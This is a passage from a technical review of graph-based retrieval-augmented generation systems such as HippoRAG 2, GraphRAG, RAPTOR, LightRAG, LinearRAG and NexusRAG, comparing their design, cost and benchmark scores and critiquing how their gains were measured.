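The reader model can also answer from its own knowledge when retrieval fails, which hides the failure. When Lau and colleagues ran HippoRAG 2 with a weaker embedding model, it retrieved every supporting passage and led to a correct answer on 21.5% of MuSiQue questions, while the average F1 was 43.2. F1 gives partial credit, so the two are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that many of the good answers did not rest on complete evidence.

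LV-Eval, where the reader scored only 6.0 without retrieval, is closer to the case of a company searching files that no model has seen, and no system did well on it.

### Which change did the work

To separate the effects of the changes, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time. The figures are recall@5 in per cent.

| Version | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
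| Full HippoRAG 2 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 87.1 |
| Question's entities matched to nodes | 53.8 | 91.2 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| Whole question matched to nodes | 44.9 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 59.6 |
| No passage nodes | 63.7 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 81.0 |
| No filter | 73.0 | 90.7 | 95.4 | 86.4 |

Matching the question to triples matters most. With the old entity matching, HippoRAG 2 scores almost the same as the first HippoRAG on all three datasets, even though its graph contains the passages. Comparing the whole question with single phrases scores even lower, which the researchers attribute to the difference in scale between a question and a phrase.

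Passage nodes raise recall by 11 points on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA once triple matching is in place. The filter raises it by only 1.7 points on MuSiQue and 0.9 on HotpotQA, lowers it slightly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and requires a language model call for every question. An application that needs fast answers could probably do without the filter.

### A hundred incomplete retrievals

The researchers also examined 100 questions for which HippoRAG 2 missed at least one supporting passage. Of these, 26 had two hops, 41 had three and 33 had four. Four-hop questions are about twice as common among these failures as in the MuSiQue test questions, where they make up about a sixth. The counts are fairly clear, although the second example in the researchers' table of cases shows triples that do not belong to its question.

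In 7 cases, none of the five retrieved triples contained a phrase from a supporting passage. After filtering, the number rose to 26, so the filter had discarded every useful phrase in 19 cases. In 18 of the 26, the filter returned an empty list and the system fell back on dense retrieval.

One of these questions asks where a district is located. It identifies the district only as the place where someone preached about devotion to Mary, and that person only as someone who wanted to reform the religion of Bernhard Lichtenberg, a Catholic priest. All five retrieved triples were about Lichtenberg, and four of them covered his being a priest or theologian or his beatification by the Catholic Church. The filter rejected all five, perhaps because none mentions a district or a sermon. Dense retrieval still found three of the four supporting passages but missed the one on the district of Wittenberg,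 which contains the answer.

In 50 of the 100 cases, at least half of the seed phrases came from supporting passages, but the walk still did not return all of those passages. The researchers attribute these failures to the graph search. Poor seeds may have caused some of them, though, since a seed counts as good even if it comes from the easy first passage and is far from the last one in the graph.

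They also found only 2 cases in which the seeds and their direct neighbours included no phrase from a supporting passage, and they infer that the graph generally contains most of the information needed. The test is lenient, because a single phrase from one of four supporting passages is enough to pass it.

### Independent tests

Two papers from 2026 reran HippoRAG 2 on the same 1,000 questions per data set. Both present rival systems, so there was no incentive to overstate HippoRAG 2's results. Each cell gives recall@5 for the embedding model alone, then for HippoRAG 2 using that model.

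| Test | Embedding model | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | NV-Embed-v2 | 69.7 → 74.7 | 76.5 → 90.4 | 94.5 → 96.3 |
| *Read the Route* | NV-Embed-v2 | 69.3 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 93.4 | 94.4 → 95.7 |
| Lau and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small | 55.4 → 61.4 | 70.8 → 85.9 | 81.3 → 87.1 |

The original gains hold up well, and HippoRAG 2's advantage is larger when the measure is whether all the needed passages are retrieved. On 800 of the MuSiQue questions, *Read the Route* found an all-recall@5 of 48.5% for HippoRAG 2 and 38.9% for NV-Embed-v2. HippoRAG 2 does worse at the top of the list. On HotpotQA, its recall@2 was 80.4%, against 84.0% for NV-Embed-v2.

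Breaking the MuSiQue result down by the number of hops gives a surprising result:

| Hops | Questions | NV-Embed-v2 | HippoRAG 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 415 | 78.2 | 86.3 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 258 | 69.6 | 71.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 127 | 43.5 | 46.3 | 2.8 |

Most of the gain from the graph is on two-hop questions, although one would expect a graph to help most on the longest chains. The Erik Hort example suggests that this is because triple matching resolves one hop and one step of the walk completes a two-hop question. With a damping factor of 0.5, the walk has little probability left for further steps.

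The graph search also tends to drift toward well-connected nodes. Lau and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring entity nodes for 100 MuSiQue questions and found that 45.7% of the probability went to the best-connected 1% of nodes, such as "United States" or "Song". Their system, which reweights edges for each question, lowered this only to 42.5%. It also restores the named entities in the question as extra seeds with a small weight. Removing these seeds lowered recall@5 by 1.9 points on MuSiQue and 3.2 on HoVer, a set of claims that need three or four passages to check, so HippoRAG 2 seems to have gone slightly too far in dropping them.

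*Read the Route* proposes a different remedy, and its results suggest that the fixed edge weights limit retrieval more than the graph's contents do. On the 800 MuSiQue questions, HippoRAG 2's walk over triples reached a recall@5 of 75.3%, compared with 74.7% for a walk over a graph of entity descriptions and 73.8% for a walk over a graph that records only which entities occur in which passages and sentences.

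The paper's system, HyperAddress, uses the third graph. After a first walk over the graph, a small language model reads the top ten passages and the question without generating text. The system uses the model's attention to link entities to the descriptions in the question, raises the weights of the edges to those entities, and walks the graph again. After two rounds, recall@5 was 83.1%. Its lead over HippoRAG 2 grew from 6.0 points on two-hop questions to 11.6 on four-hop ones. It took 0.51 seconds per question, while HippoRAG 2 took 2.80 and a plain search with NV-Embed-v2 took 0.07.

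HippoRAG 2's answer scores also depend on the prompts. *RAGU* (2026), which presents another graph-based system, notes that HippoRAG 2's default prompt produces very short answers, which score better on tests with short reference answers. HippoRAG 2 led in every comparison when the other systems gave long answers. When they also had to give a single direct answer, it kept a real lead only on MuSiQue, scoring 54.4 for correct answers against 40.1.

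### New documents and conversations

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues present HippoRAG 2 as a way for a language model to keep learning without retraining, which implies frequent additions to the graph. But *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory over many medical conversations, describes HippoRAG 2 as designed to index a collection once and then answer questions. Updating the graph after every conversation would have taken too long, so the benchmark's developers stored the text and built the graph once, after the last conversation.

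Members of the original team later studied memory for conversations. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) compared HippoRAG 2 with NV-Embed-v2 on two sets of questions about long conversations and two about the timing of events. HippoRAG 2 scored slightly higher on one set of each kind and slightly lower on the other, and all four differences were within the margin of error. HippoRAG 2's graph does not treat time specially, so it cannot easily find what happened before a given date or put events in order.

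REMem stores short, dated summaries of events along with triples that can carry start and end dates. It replaces the single walk with a language model that searches this graph using a set of tools, follows links from what it finds, filters by date and decides when it has enough to answer. On Test of Time, one of the two sets about timing, REMem got 93.1% of the answers exactly right, compared with 66.9% for HippoRAG 2 and 79.7% for a reader given the whole text. On REALTALK, which contains real conversations between people, REMem scored 65.3%, HippoRAG 2 55.8% and the reader with the whole text 65.1%.

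## Microsoft GraphRAG, RAPTOR and LightRAG

HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 use a graph to find passages, then give the reader model the original text. In Microsoft GraphRAG, RAPTOR and LightRAG, a language model also writes new text about the collection, mostly summaries, and the system searches that text. These three systems were designed for questions about a whole collection or a long document rather than questions that link two facts.

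### Questions about a whole collection

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, built Microsoft GraphRAG for questions such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Every passage contributes a little to the answer, so no small set of passages is enough, and a dense search returns whichever ones resemble the wording of the question. Recall@k has no meaning here because there is no specific set of supporting passages to find. There is also no reference answer to compare with.

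A multi-hop question instead depends on a few specific passages. An overview of the collection's themes won't include which county Erik Hort's birthplace is in.

### Microsoft GraphRAG

The system cuts documents into chunks of 600 tokens, each overlapping the next by 100. A language model then lists and briefly describes the entities and relationships in each chunk. In the paper's example, the model extracts the entities NeoChip and Quantum Systems from a news item about a chipmaker, along with the relationship that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip went public.

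Entities with exactly the same name become one node, and the model condenses their descriptions into one. A relationship that appears in several chunks gets a heavier edge. "US" and "United States" would remain separate nodes, but Edge and colleagues argue that this does little harm because duplicates usually end up in the same summary. Duplicates would do more harm in a system that has to follow links from one fact to the next.

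The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing up networks, then sorts the nodes into communities with many internal links and few external ones. It divides each community again until no further division is possible, producing a hierarchy. The language model writes a report on every community. For the smallest ones, it reads the descriptions of the nodes and edges, starting with the best-connected, until the prompt is full. If a larger community has too many descriptions to fit, the system replaces some of them with the reports on its sub-communities.

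Global search answers a question from all the reports at one level of the hierarchy. It shuffles the reports and splits them into batches. The language model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system drops answers rated 0 and puts the rest into a final prompt, highest-rated first. The model then writes the full answer from that prompt.

The level determines how many tokens the model must read per question. For a million tokens of podcast transcripts, the top level had 34 reports totaling 26,657 tokens, and the lowest had 1,310 reports totaling 746,100. Edge and colleagues used prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the top level needs at least 4 batches per question and the lowest at least 94.

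The released software also offers local search for questions about particular entities. It uses embeddings to match the question to entity descriptions, then gives the reader model the closest entities with their relationships, related community reports and source text.

### RAPTOR

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree of summaries without extracting entities. It cuts the text into chunks of about 100 tokens, groups chunks with similar embeddings and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarize each group. It then groups and summarizes the summaries, and repeats this until no further grouping is possible. On average, a summary covers 6.7 texts and is 28% as long as those texts combined.

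To form the groups, RAPTOR first compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions, because distances become unreliable in very long vectors. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the vectors as coming from several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A chunk can belong to more than one cloud and so contribute to more than one summary. The system chooses the number of clouds that gives the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

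BIC = m · ln N − 2 · ln L

Here N is the number of chunks, m is the number of parameters in the model, and L measures how well the model fits the data. The criterion favours an extra cloud only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the parameters it adds.

Sarthi and colleagues tried two ways of searching the tree. One starts at the top and descends through the most relevant branches. The other puts all the chunks and summaries into one pool and picks those closest to the question, up to 2,000 tokens, or about 20 texts. The second method did better in a trial on 20 documents, so they used it in their main tests.

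The RAPTOR paper uses the example question of how Cinderella finds her happy ending. Dense retrieval returned chunks about her transformation and the ball, and GPT-4 replied that it could not determine the answer. RAPTOR returned summaries that covered the story from the fairy godmother to the glass slipper, and GPT-4 answered correctly.

RAPTOR's measured gains are smaller than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 20-point improvement on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens. That figure compares RAPTOR with GPT-4 as its reader (82.6%) against an earlier system with a much weaker reader (62.3%). With GPT-3 as the reader for both, RAPTOR scored 62.4% and dense retrieval 60.4%. Grouping chunks by similarity before summarizing them added less than a point over summarizing neighbouring chunks.

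Sarthi and colleagues also show that for one story, searching all levels of the tree scored 73.7%, while searching only the original chunks scored 57.9%. These scores match 14 and 11 correct answers out of 19, so the difference is probably three questions.

### LightRAG

*LightRAG* (Guo et al., 2024) kept the entity graph but dropped the community reports to save computation. A language model writes a paragraph for each entity and relationship, summarizing the relevant text. The system stores an entity's paragraph only under the entity's name, but it can store a relationship's paragraph under several search keys, including broad themes such as "agriculture" for the relationship between honey bees and industrial agriculture.

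The language model also extracts specific and broad keywords from each question. LightRAG matches the specific keywords with entities, which suits questions like "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" It matches the broad ones with the themes of relationships, which suits questions like "How does artificial intelligence affect education?" It then adds the immediate neighbours of these matches and gives the reader model the summaries and excerpts from the source text.

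This search can cross one link beyond its matches, which might be enough for a two-hop question. But it has no equivalent of HippoRAG's random walk to rank the neighbours, so a well-connected entity brings in a lot of irrelevant text.

### Why summaries can hurt short factual answers

Compression removes details, and a short factual question usually depends on one detail. RAPTOR's summaries are 72% shorter than the text they summarize. Microsoft GraphRAG puts the best-connected entities into its prompts first, so an obscure footballer such as Erik Hort would be among the first left out.

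Grouping by similarity also tends to separate the facts that a multi-hop question needs. RAPTOR would probably group the Hort passage with passages about other footballers and the Montebello passage with passages about other villages, and neither group's summary would connect the two.

Summaries can also contain errors. Sarthi and colleagues checked 150 by hand and found invented content in six (4%), including a claim that two characters were sisters, which the text did not say. The errors did not spread to higher levels or visibly affect answers to the questions they tested, which were about long documents. An invented family relationship would affect answers more on a test such as 2WikiMultiHopQA, where many questions are about relatives.

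RAPTOR retrieves summaries alongside the original passages, so a summary can take a passage's place in the results. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested RAPTOR with NV-Embed-v2, the embedding model they used for their other systems, its recall@5 on MuSiQue was 57.8%, compared with 69.7% for the embedding model alone. They attribute the drop to noise from the generated summaries. The actual loss may be smaller than the drop in recall, since a summary can contain a needed fact without counting as a supporting passage, but the answers also got worse.

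New documents make summaries out of date. When a passage joins a RAPTOR group, the model has to rewrite that group's summary and every summary above it. In Microsoft GraphRAG, new entities can change the communities themselves. LightRAG only has to merge the new nodes and edges into the existing graph, but by default it stops updating an entity's description once the entity has reached a set number of chunks, according to the *LightRAG* page from HKUDS, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the software. A later fact about a well-documented entity may therefore never enter its description.

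Generating this text can also take a lot of computation. To index the MuSiQue passages, Microsoft GraphRAG's language model processed 115.5 million input tokens and generated 36.1 million output tokens. LightRAG used 68.5 million and 18.3 million, HippoRAG 2 used 9.2 million and 3.0 million, and RAPTOR used 1.7 million and 0.2 million.

### Scores on multi-hop questions

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ran all three systems in their tests of HippoRAG 2. Each cell gives answer F1 with Llama-3.3-70B, then with GPT-4o-mini.

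| Test set | No retrieval | NV-Embed-v2 | RAPTOR | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 26.1 / 22.0 | 45.7 / 46.0 | 28.9 / 39.2 | 38.5 / 42.0 | 1.6 / 9.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 42.8 / 36.3 | 61.5 / 60.8 | 52.1 / 48.4 | 58.6 / 61.0 | 11.6 / 12.1 |
| HotpotQA | 47.3 / 41.0 | 75.3 / 71.0 | 69.5 / 64.7 | 68.6 / 67.6 | 2.4 / 20.2 |
| LV-Eval | 6.0 / 5.0 | 9.8 / 10.0 | 5.0 / 9.2 | 11.2 / 11.0 | 1.0 / 5.0 |
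| NarrativeQA | 12.9 / 14.1 | 25.7 / 24.2 | 21.4 / 21.8 | 23.0 / 20.9 | 3.7 / 9.0 |

A plain search with a strong embedding model beat all three on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA, even though NarrativeQA's questions about long stories are closer to what RAPTOR was built for. Microsoft GraphRAG did slightly better than the plain search only on the small LV-Eval set and, with GPT-4o-mini, on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

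These scores come from a competitor's reproductions, and LightRAG's in particular look like a malfunction. Llama scored 26.1 on MuSiQue with no documents and 1.6 with LightRAG, so something other than weak retrieval must have gone wrong. The model may have declined to answer whenever the retrieved descriptions lacked the needed fact, but the paper doesn't explain the low score.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues ran LightRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG in local mode with their default prompts, asked for a short phrase, and then had a model rephrase the response using HippoRAG 2's prompt. Local mode is sensible for factual questions, but it leaves out LightRAG's search by theme and Microsoft GraphRAG's global search.

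RAPTOR's score on MuSiQue rose ten points from 28.9 when GPT-4o-mini replaced Llama, while the plain search gained only 0.3. RAPTOR's result therefore depends heavily on the language model, and the Llama score probably understates its performance. Even with GPT-4o-mini, RAPTOR scored almost seven points below the plain search.

### How the original gains were measured

Questions about a whole collection have no reference answers, so Edge and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They gave a model a short description of a collection and had it invent five users, five tasks per user and five questions per task, for 125 questions in all. For each question, the judge compared two systems' answers and picked the better one or declared a tie, separately for comprehensiveness, diversity and "empowerment", meaning how well the answer helps a reader understand the topic. The judge also compared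 the answers on directness as a check, since a long and varied answer should lose on it.

On the podcast transcripts, the global methods beat plain RAG in 72–83% of comparisons on comprehensiveness and 75–82% on diversity. On news articles, the figures were 72–80% and 62–71%. Plain RAG won on directness, as expected, and the results for empowerment were mixed.

One of these global methods used no graph. It produced partial and final answers in the same way, but from the original text instead of community reports, and did almost as well. Reports from the best community levels beat it on comprehensiveness 57% of the time on the podcasts and 64% on the news.

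Edge and colleagues also counted the distinct factual claims in each answer. The global methods averaged 31 to 34 claims and plain RAG 25 to 27, with no significant difference between global methods that used community reports and those that used the original text. Most of the gain in quality therefore seems to come from reading the whole collection. The graph mainly reduces the amount of text to process, since the top-level reports contain less than 3% as many tokens as the source text. The count doesn't measure whether the claims are true, and Edge and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison of fabrication rates is still needed.

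Guo and colleagues generated questions to test LightRAG in the same way, from collections of college textbooks. They reported that, on the agriculture textbooks, LightRAG won 66.7% of its comparisons with plain RAG and 56.4% of those with Microsoft GraphRAG.

### The re-test

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found that language models used as judges can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. They ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had a judge compare the two sets of answers, which should have won about equally often. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, one set won 90% of the time and the other 10%. The winning answers were longer and came first in the prompt. Four other language models made the same mistake.

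In separate experiments that isolated the causes, swapping the order of the two answers could change the win rate by more than 30 points. In answers of about 200 tokens, a 25-token difference in length could produce a gap of more than 50 points between the win rates, and adding meaningless words sometimes helped an answer win. Results also varied by chance. In five repeated comparisons of plain RAG with FastGraphRAG, an open-source system that uses PageRank to rank what it retrieves, each system won twice and they tied once.

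The questions were also poor. For the first Harry Potter novel, the usual method produced questions the book cannot answer, such as one about which quantitative methods can predict box office success. Forty people rated a sample of these questions 2.92 out of 5 for whether the text could answer them.

Zeng and colleagues therefore changed both the questions and the judging. They built a knowledge graph from each collection and sampled single entities, single relationships and larger connected parts of the graph. A model then used the samples and the source text to write 50 questions for each kind of sample. The same 40 people rated these questions 4.40.

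Before judging, they had the system with the shorter answer rewrite it to match the length of the longer one, and discarded the 15% of pairs that still differed by more than ten words. The judge scored each pair in both orders, and equal totals counted as a tie. They repeated the whole comparison 25 times.

On the agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's win rate against plain RAG fell from the reported 66.7% to 39.1%, and its win rate against Microsoft GraphRAG fell from 56.4% to 32.3%. Part of the drop comes from allowing ties, which made up over 20% of outcomes in most comparisons. Averaged over three collections, plain RAG slightly outperformed LightRAG. FastGraphRAG did best and Microsoft GraphRAG second, but both led plain RAG by less than 8 points.

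The cost was much higher. Microsoft GraphRAG used about 326,000 tokens per question, LightRAG 19,650, FastGraphRAG 16,529 and plain RAG 4,213.

The re-test is good evidence that the earlier win rates were inflated, but weaker evidence about questions that span a whole collection. Two thirds of its questions concern a single entity or relationship, and Microsoft GraphRAG's global search was not meant for those. On questions about larger parts of the graph, plain RAG did much worse than on the other questions, and the graph methods' advantage generally grew with the size of the collection. Matching answer lengths may also remove a real advantage when an answer is longer because it covers more.

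Other choices favoured the graph methods, because the questions came from a knowledge graph much like the ones these systems build. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers and judged them, so its biases could still affect the results.

### Current versions

Microsoft released a preliminary version of GraphRAG in July 2024 and announced version 1.0 that December in *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0*. Version 3.0 split the software into smaller packages and changed the configuration layout, but its release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github microsoft/graphrag v3.0.0*, list no new search method. On the software's download page, Microsoft describes the code as a demonstration and not an officially supported product, warns that indexing can be expensive, and advises users to start small.

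Microsoft also offers LazyGraphRAG through Microsoft Discovery, its research platform. LazyGraphRAG doesn't run the language model until someone asks a question, which avoids most of the computation needed to summarize documents that nobody asks about.

RAPTOR remains a standard baseline for newer summary trees, including *DTCRS* (2026), which tests on the same three sets of questions about long documents.

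LightRAG has changed the most. Zeng and colleagues blamed its weak results on irrelevant text brought in through neighbouring entities and on the lack of a good ranking step. In August 2025, HKUDS added a reranker, a model that reorders the retrieved text by relevance to the question, and made "mix" the default mode, which combines the searches by entity and by theme with an ordinary search of the original passages. The score of 1.6 on MuSiQue came from the local mode, which lacks the passage search, so it is a poor guide to how the current default performs.

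## LinearRAG and its missed linking documents

HippoRAG 2 needs a language model to extract triples from every passage, which takes millions of tokens even for a small collection. LinearRAG, which researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University released in October 2025, skips this step. It links entities directly to the sentences and passages that mention them, so it uses a language model only to write the answer.

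### A graph without relations

*LinearRAG* argues that relations are hard to extract and that the search doesn't need them, because it only needs to identify which passages mention the same entity. No single triple can capture the full meaning of a sentence like "Rachel reluctantly agreed to go running with Phoebe", and the reader model gets the original sentence anyway.

LinearRAG builds its index by splitting each passage into sentences at full stops and similar marks. A small model from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, then finds the named entities. LinearRAG links each entity to every sentence and passage that contains it. If a sentence names both Alhandra and his birthplace, Vila Franca de Xira, it connects the two in the graph without a "born in" label.

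Two tables of ones and zeros store these links, M for sentences and entities and C for passages and entities. A sentence has at most about four entities and a passage about ten, so the tables are mostly zeros and their storage grows in proportion to the collection. An embedding model also computes a vector for every entity, sentence and passage. Adding a passage requires processing only that passage.

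### The two-stage search

LinearRAG first looks for entities that could connect the question to its answer. spaCy extracts the entities from the question, and the system matches each one to the most similar entity in the graph. The similarity becomes that entity's starting score. The system also measures how similar the question is to every sentence, then spreads the scores in rounds:

aₜ = max( Mᵀ (σ ⊙ M aₜ₋₁), aₜ₋₁ )

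Here aₜ holds the entity scores after round t, σ holds each sentence's similarity to the question, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. M aₜ₋₁ adds up, for each sentence, the scores of the entities mentioned in that sentence. The system multiplies this sum by the sentence's similarity to the question and passes the result to every entity in the sentence. An entity keeps its old score if that is higher.

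LinearRAG uses sentence similarity in place of the missing relation labels. A question about someone's birthplace should resemble a sentence about their birth more than one about a transfer between football clubs. After each round, the system drops new entities whose scores fall below a cut-off and stops when no new ones remain. It rarely needs more than four rounds.

LinearRAG then ranks the passages with Personalized PageRank, the random walk that HippoRAG uses, on a graph of entities and passages. A passage's starting score depends mainly on the entities it contains and slightly on its own similarity to the question. Repeated mentions of an entity add less and less because the formula takes their logarithm, a safeguard that the first HippoRAG lacked. Entities found in later rounds also count for less.

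One example question in the paper is about the nationality of the husband of Beatrice I, Countess of Burgundy. LinearRAG's search started from Beatrice, reached Frederick Barbarossa through a sentence about her marriage, and reached Germany through a sentence about his election as king. HippoRAG 2 retrieved a passage on Barbarossa's election but nothing that identified him as Beatrice's husband, and the reader model answered "French".

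### Cost and accuracy against HippoRAG 2

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, LinearRAG built its index in 250 seconds and used no language model tokens, while HippoRAG 2 took 1,147 seconds and used 6.2 million tokens. LinearRAG's search took 0.09 seconds per question, compared with 1.69 for HippoRAG 2.

The researchers also compared answers, using GPT-4o-mini both to write them and to judge whether they matched the reference. The questions came from the three standard test sets and Medical, a GraphRAG-Bench set of questions about US cancer-treatment guidelines. The figures are the percentage of answers judged correct.

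| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search, top 5 passages | 58.6 | 43.0 | 29.6 | 61.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 60.8 |
| LinearRAG | 66.5 | 63.7 | 37.0 | 63.7 |

Every system used all-mpnet-base-v2, a small embedding model. This probably put HippoRAG 2 at a disadvantage, since it improves with a better embedding model. In this test it scored lower than the first HippoRAG on 2WikiMultiHopQA (55.0 against 59.9). The researchers tried LinearRAG with three other embedding models, all smaller than NV-Embed-v2.

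An outside comparison found the opposite. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, gave a language model different retrievers to search with over several rounds. HippoRAG 2 beat LinearRAG by 3 to 17 points on all three multi-hop sets under both of their untrained search procedures. Indexing with LinearRAG incurred no language model fees, while HippoRAG 2 cost $2.85 per million tokens of text. However, each LinearRAG search took 1.18 seconds, against 1.00 for HippoRAG 2.

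How much indexing time LinearRAG saves by not using a language model also depends on which model the other system uses. In the LinearRAG paper's test on ten million tokens of Wikipedia text, LinearRAG took 51 minutes and the first HippoRAG took 3.8 hours. In a later test with a locally run Qwen model, LinearRAG took 2.3 hours and HippoRAG took 28.

### What counts as a miss

That later test comes from *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, published in September 2026. The paper reran LinearRAG on the same four test sets and sorted the wrong answers by cause. It classed most of them as retrieval misses, meaning the search had not returned the evidence needed to answer the question.

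On three of the sets, the paper divides misses into two kinds, though it doesn't formally define a miss. Either the search failed to retrieve the bridge entity, or it retrieved the bridge entity but not the passage with the answer. All figures are percentages of the wrong answers.

| Test set | All misses | Bridge entity not retrieved | Answer passage missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 98.4 | – | – |
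| HotpotQA | 82.3 | 16.1 | 66.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 75.1 | 27.4 | 47.7 |
| Medical | 99.6 | 82.5 | 17.1 |

The remaining wrong answers, from 0.4% on Medical to 24.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, came after successful retrieval.

The researchers conclude that bridge failures dominate, but their figures support this only on Medical. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the search usually found the bridge and then missed the passage beyond it. The Medical figure is also the least reliable, because some Medical questions ask for a single fact and need no bridge, and the researchers name only HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA as having annotated bridge evidence.

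The counts also seem a little high. LinearRAG answered 30.5% of the HotpotQA questions wrongly, and the answer passage was missing in 66.2% of those cases, or 20.2% of all questions. But the paper's separate recall test implies that the answer was absent from the top five passages for only 17.2% of questions. The two counts may use different criteria for whether a passage contains the answer.

### How the bridge entity loses its score

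The researchers trace many of these misses to how LinearRAG weights sentences. A linking sentence often has little in common with the question, and this low similarity reduces the score that reaches the bridge entity. If the score falls below the cut-off, the search drops the entity.

Scores also shrink with every hop. In the question about the county of Erik Hort's birthplace, suppose Hort starts at 1 and, using made-up similarities, the sentence on his birth has a similarity of 0.5. Montebello then gets 0.5. If the sentence that places Montebello in Rockland County has a similarity of 0.4, the county gets 0.2. LinearRAG's cut-off is 0.4 on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.1 on MuSiQue. At a similarity of 0.5 per sentence, an entity four links away would get about 0.06 along a single chain, below even the MuSiQue cut-off.

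One HotpotQA question asks what is unique about a forum where an American poet, memoirist and civil rights activist once spoke. The activist is Maya Angelou, and the forum is the Ford Hall Forum, the oldest free public lecture series in the United States. LinearRAG returned passages on other poets and one on the American Pit Bull Terrier, and the reader model answered "the United Nations". The question doesn't name anyone, so the search may have started from the word "American" alone.

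Sentence weighting can also favour the wrong entity. One 2WikiMultiHopQA question asks when the mother of Archduke Karl Pius of Austria was born. The linking sentence names both his parents, Leopold Salvator and Blanca of Spain, and LinearRAG gives every entity in a sentence the same weight. It retrieved the father's biography but not the mother's.

### A second path between entities

The researchers' repair, NexusRAG, keeps LinearRAG's graph and adds direct links between entities. It computes the weight of a link in advance, without reference to any question:

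wᵢⱼ = α · cᵢⱼ + (1 − α) · sᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ measures how often entities i and j occur in the same sentence, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of their embeddings. Both are rescaled, and α is 0.5. Each entity keeps at most five neighbours, all with a weight of at least 0.5, and has about two on average.

In each round, scores first spread through sentences as before, but the link weight limits the score a neighbour can receive. An entity that shares a sentence but is not a neighbour gets only the cut-off score, which is too low to spread further. Leopold Salvator was not among Karl Pius's neighbours, so his score stayed at the cut-off. NexusRAG then retrieved the mother's biography in fifth place, and the reader gave the right date.

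Scores then spread along the direct links, regardless of how similar any sentence is to the question. An entity without a score receives its neighbour's score multiplied by the link weight, if the result reaches the cut-off. A bridge can therefore stay in the search even when its sentence is not similar to the question. NexusRAG found the Ford Hall Forum passage, which lists Angelou among the forum's past speakers.

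The link weights do not encode relations, so they would keep Leopold Salvator's score low in the same way for a question about Karl Pius's father. The direct path starts only from entities that the sentence path has just reached, so it cannot help if the search fails at the first sentence. With a cut-off of 0.4, a link of weight 0.5 passes on a score only if the source entity has a score of at least 0.8.

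### Measured gains and a rival repair

GFM-RAG, which Linhao Luo and colleagues released in 2025, uses the question to guide the search in a different way. It extracts triples as HippoRAG does, but replaces the random walk with a trained graph neural network, which updates each node from its neighbours. These updates depend on the question, so the same link can matter more for one question than for another. The table gives the percentage of answers judged correct, with GPT-4o-mini both writing and judging the answers.

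| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFM-RAG | 65.6 | 59.6 | 34.6 | 56.1 |
| LinearRAG, rerun | 69.5 | 65.0 | 38.2 | 65.3 |
| NexusRAG | 72.9 | 68.7 | 41.0 | 73.9 |

GFM-RAG beat HippoRAG 2 by 4.6 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.3 on HotpotQA, but did slightly worse on MuSiQue and 4.7 points worse on Medical. GFM-RAG needed about four million language model tokens to process the 2WikiMultiHopQA collection and took 1.2 seconds per search. NexusRAG used no tokens for indexing, added at most 25 seconds of preparation on any of the four sets, and barely changed search time.

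NexusRAG's lead over GFM-RAG is probably smaller than it looks. The GFM-RAG scores seem to be copied from the LinearRAG paper, since they match it exactly, and LinearRAG itself scored 1.2 to 3.0 points higher when the NexusRAG researchers reran it.

NexusRAG's gain over LinearRAG is more reliable, because NexusRAG also led on all four datasets with two other reader models. But the gain is only about three points on the three multi-hop datasets, and changing the judge can shift scores by more than that. When Qwen3.6 judged the same LinearRAG answers to HotpotQA, the score rose from 69.5 to 78.4.

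Retrieval improved less than answer accuracy did. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but the share of answers found in the top five passages rose only from 76.3% to 76.7%. On HotpotQA, that share rose from 82.8% to 84.8%, and the share of bridge evidence found rose from 90.0% to 93.5%. On complex medical questions, NexusRAG retrieved 94.6% of the needed evidence, up from 87.0%, but the relevance score of its passages fell from 81.6 to 68.5.

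Most of the gain on HotpotQA seems to come from suppressing wrong entities rather than from the direct links. When the researchers raised the minimum link weight from 0.5 to 0.9, more than 99% of entities lost all their neighbours, but accuracy with the Qwen reader fell only from 88.7% to 87.9%. Removing the whole mechanism lowered it to 85.6%. With hardly any links left, the system can still cap the scores of entities that merely share a sentence. The direct path mattered more on MuSiQue, which has longer chains. Removing it lowered the score by 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 for removing the cap.

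### Chains that need every link

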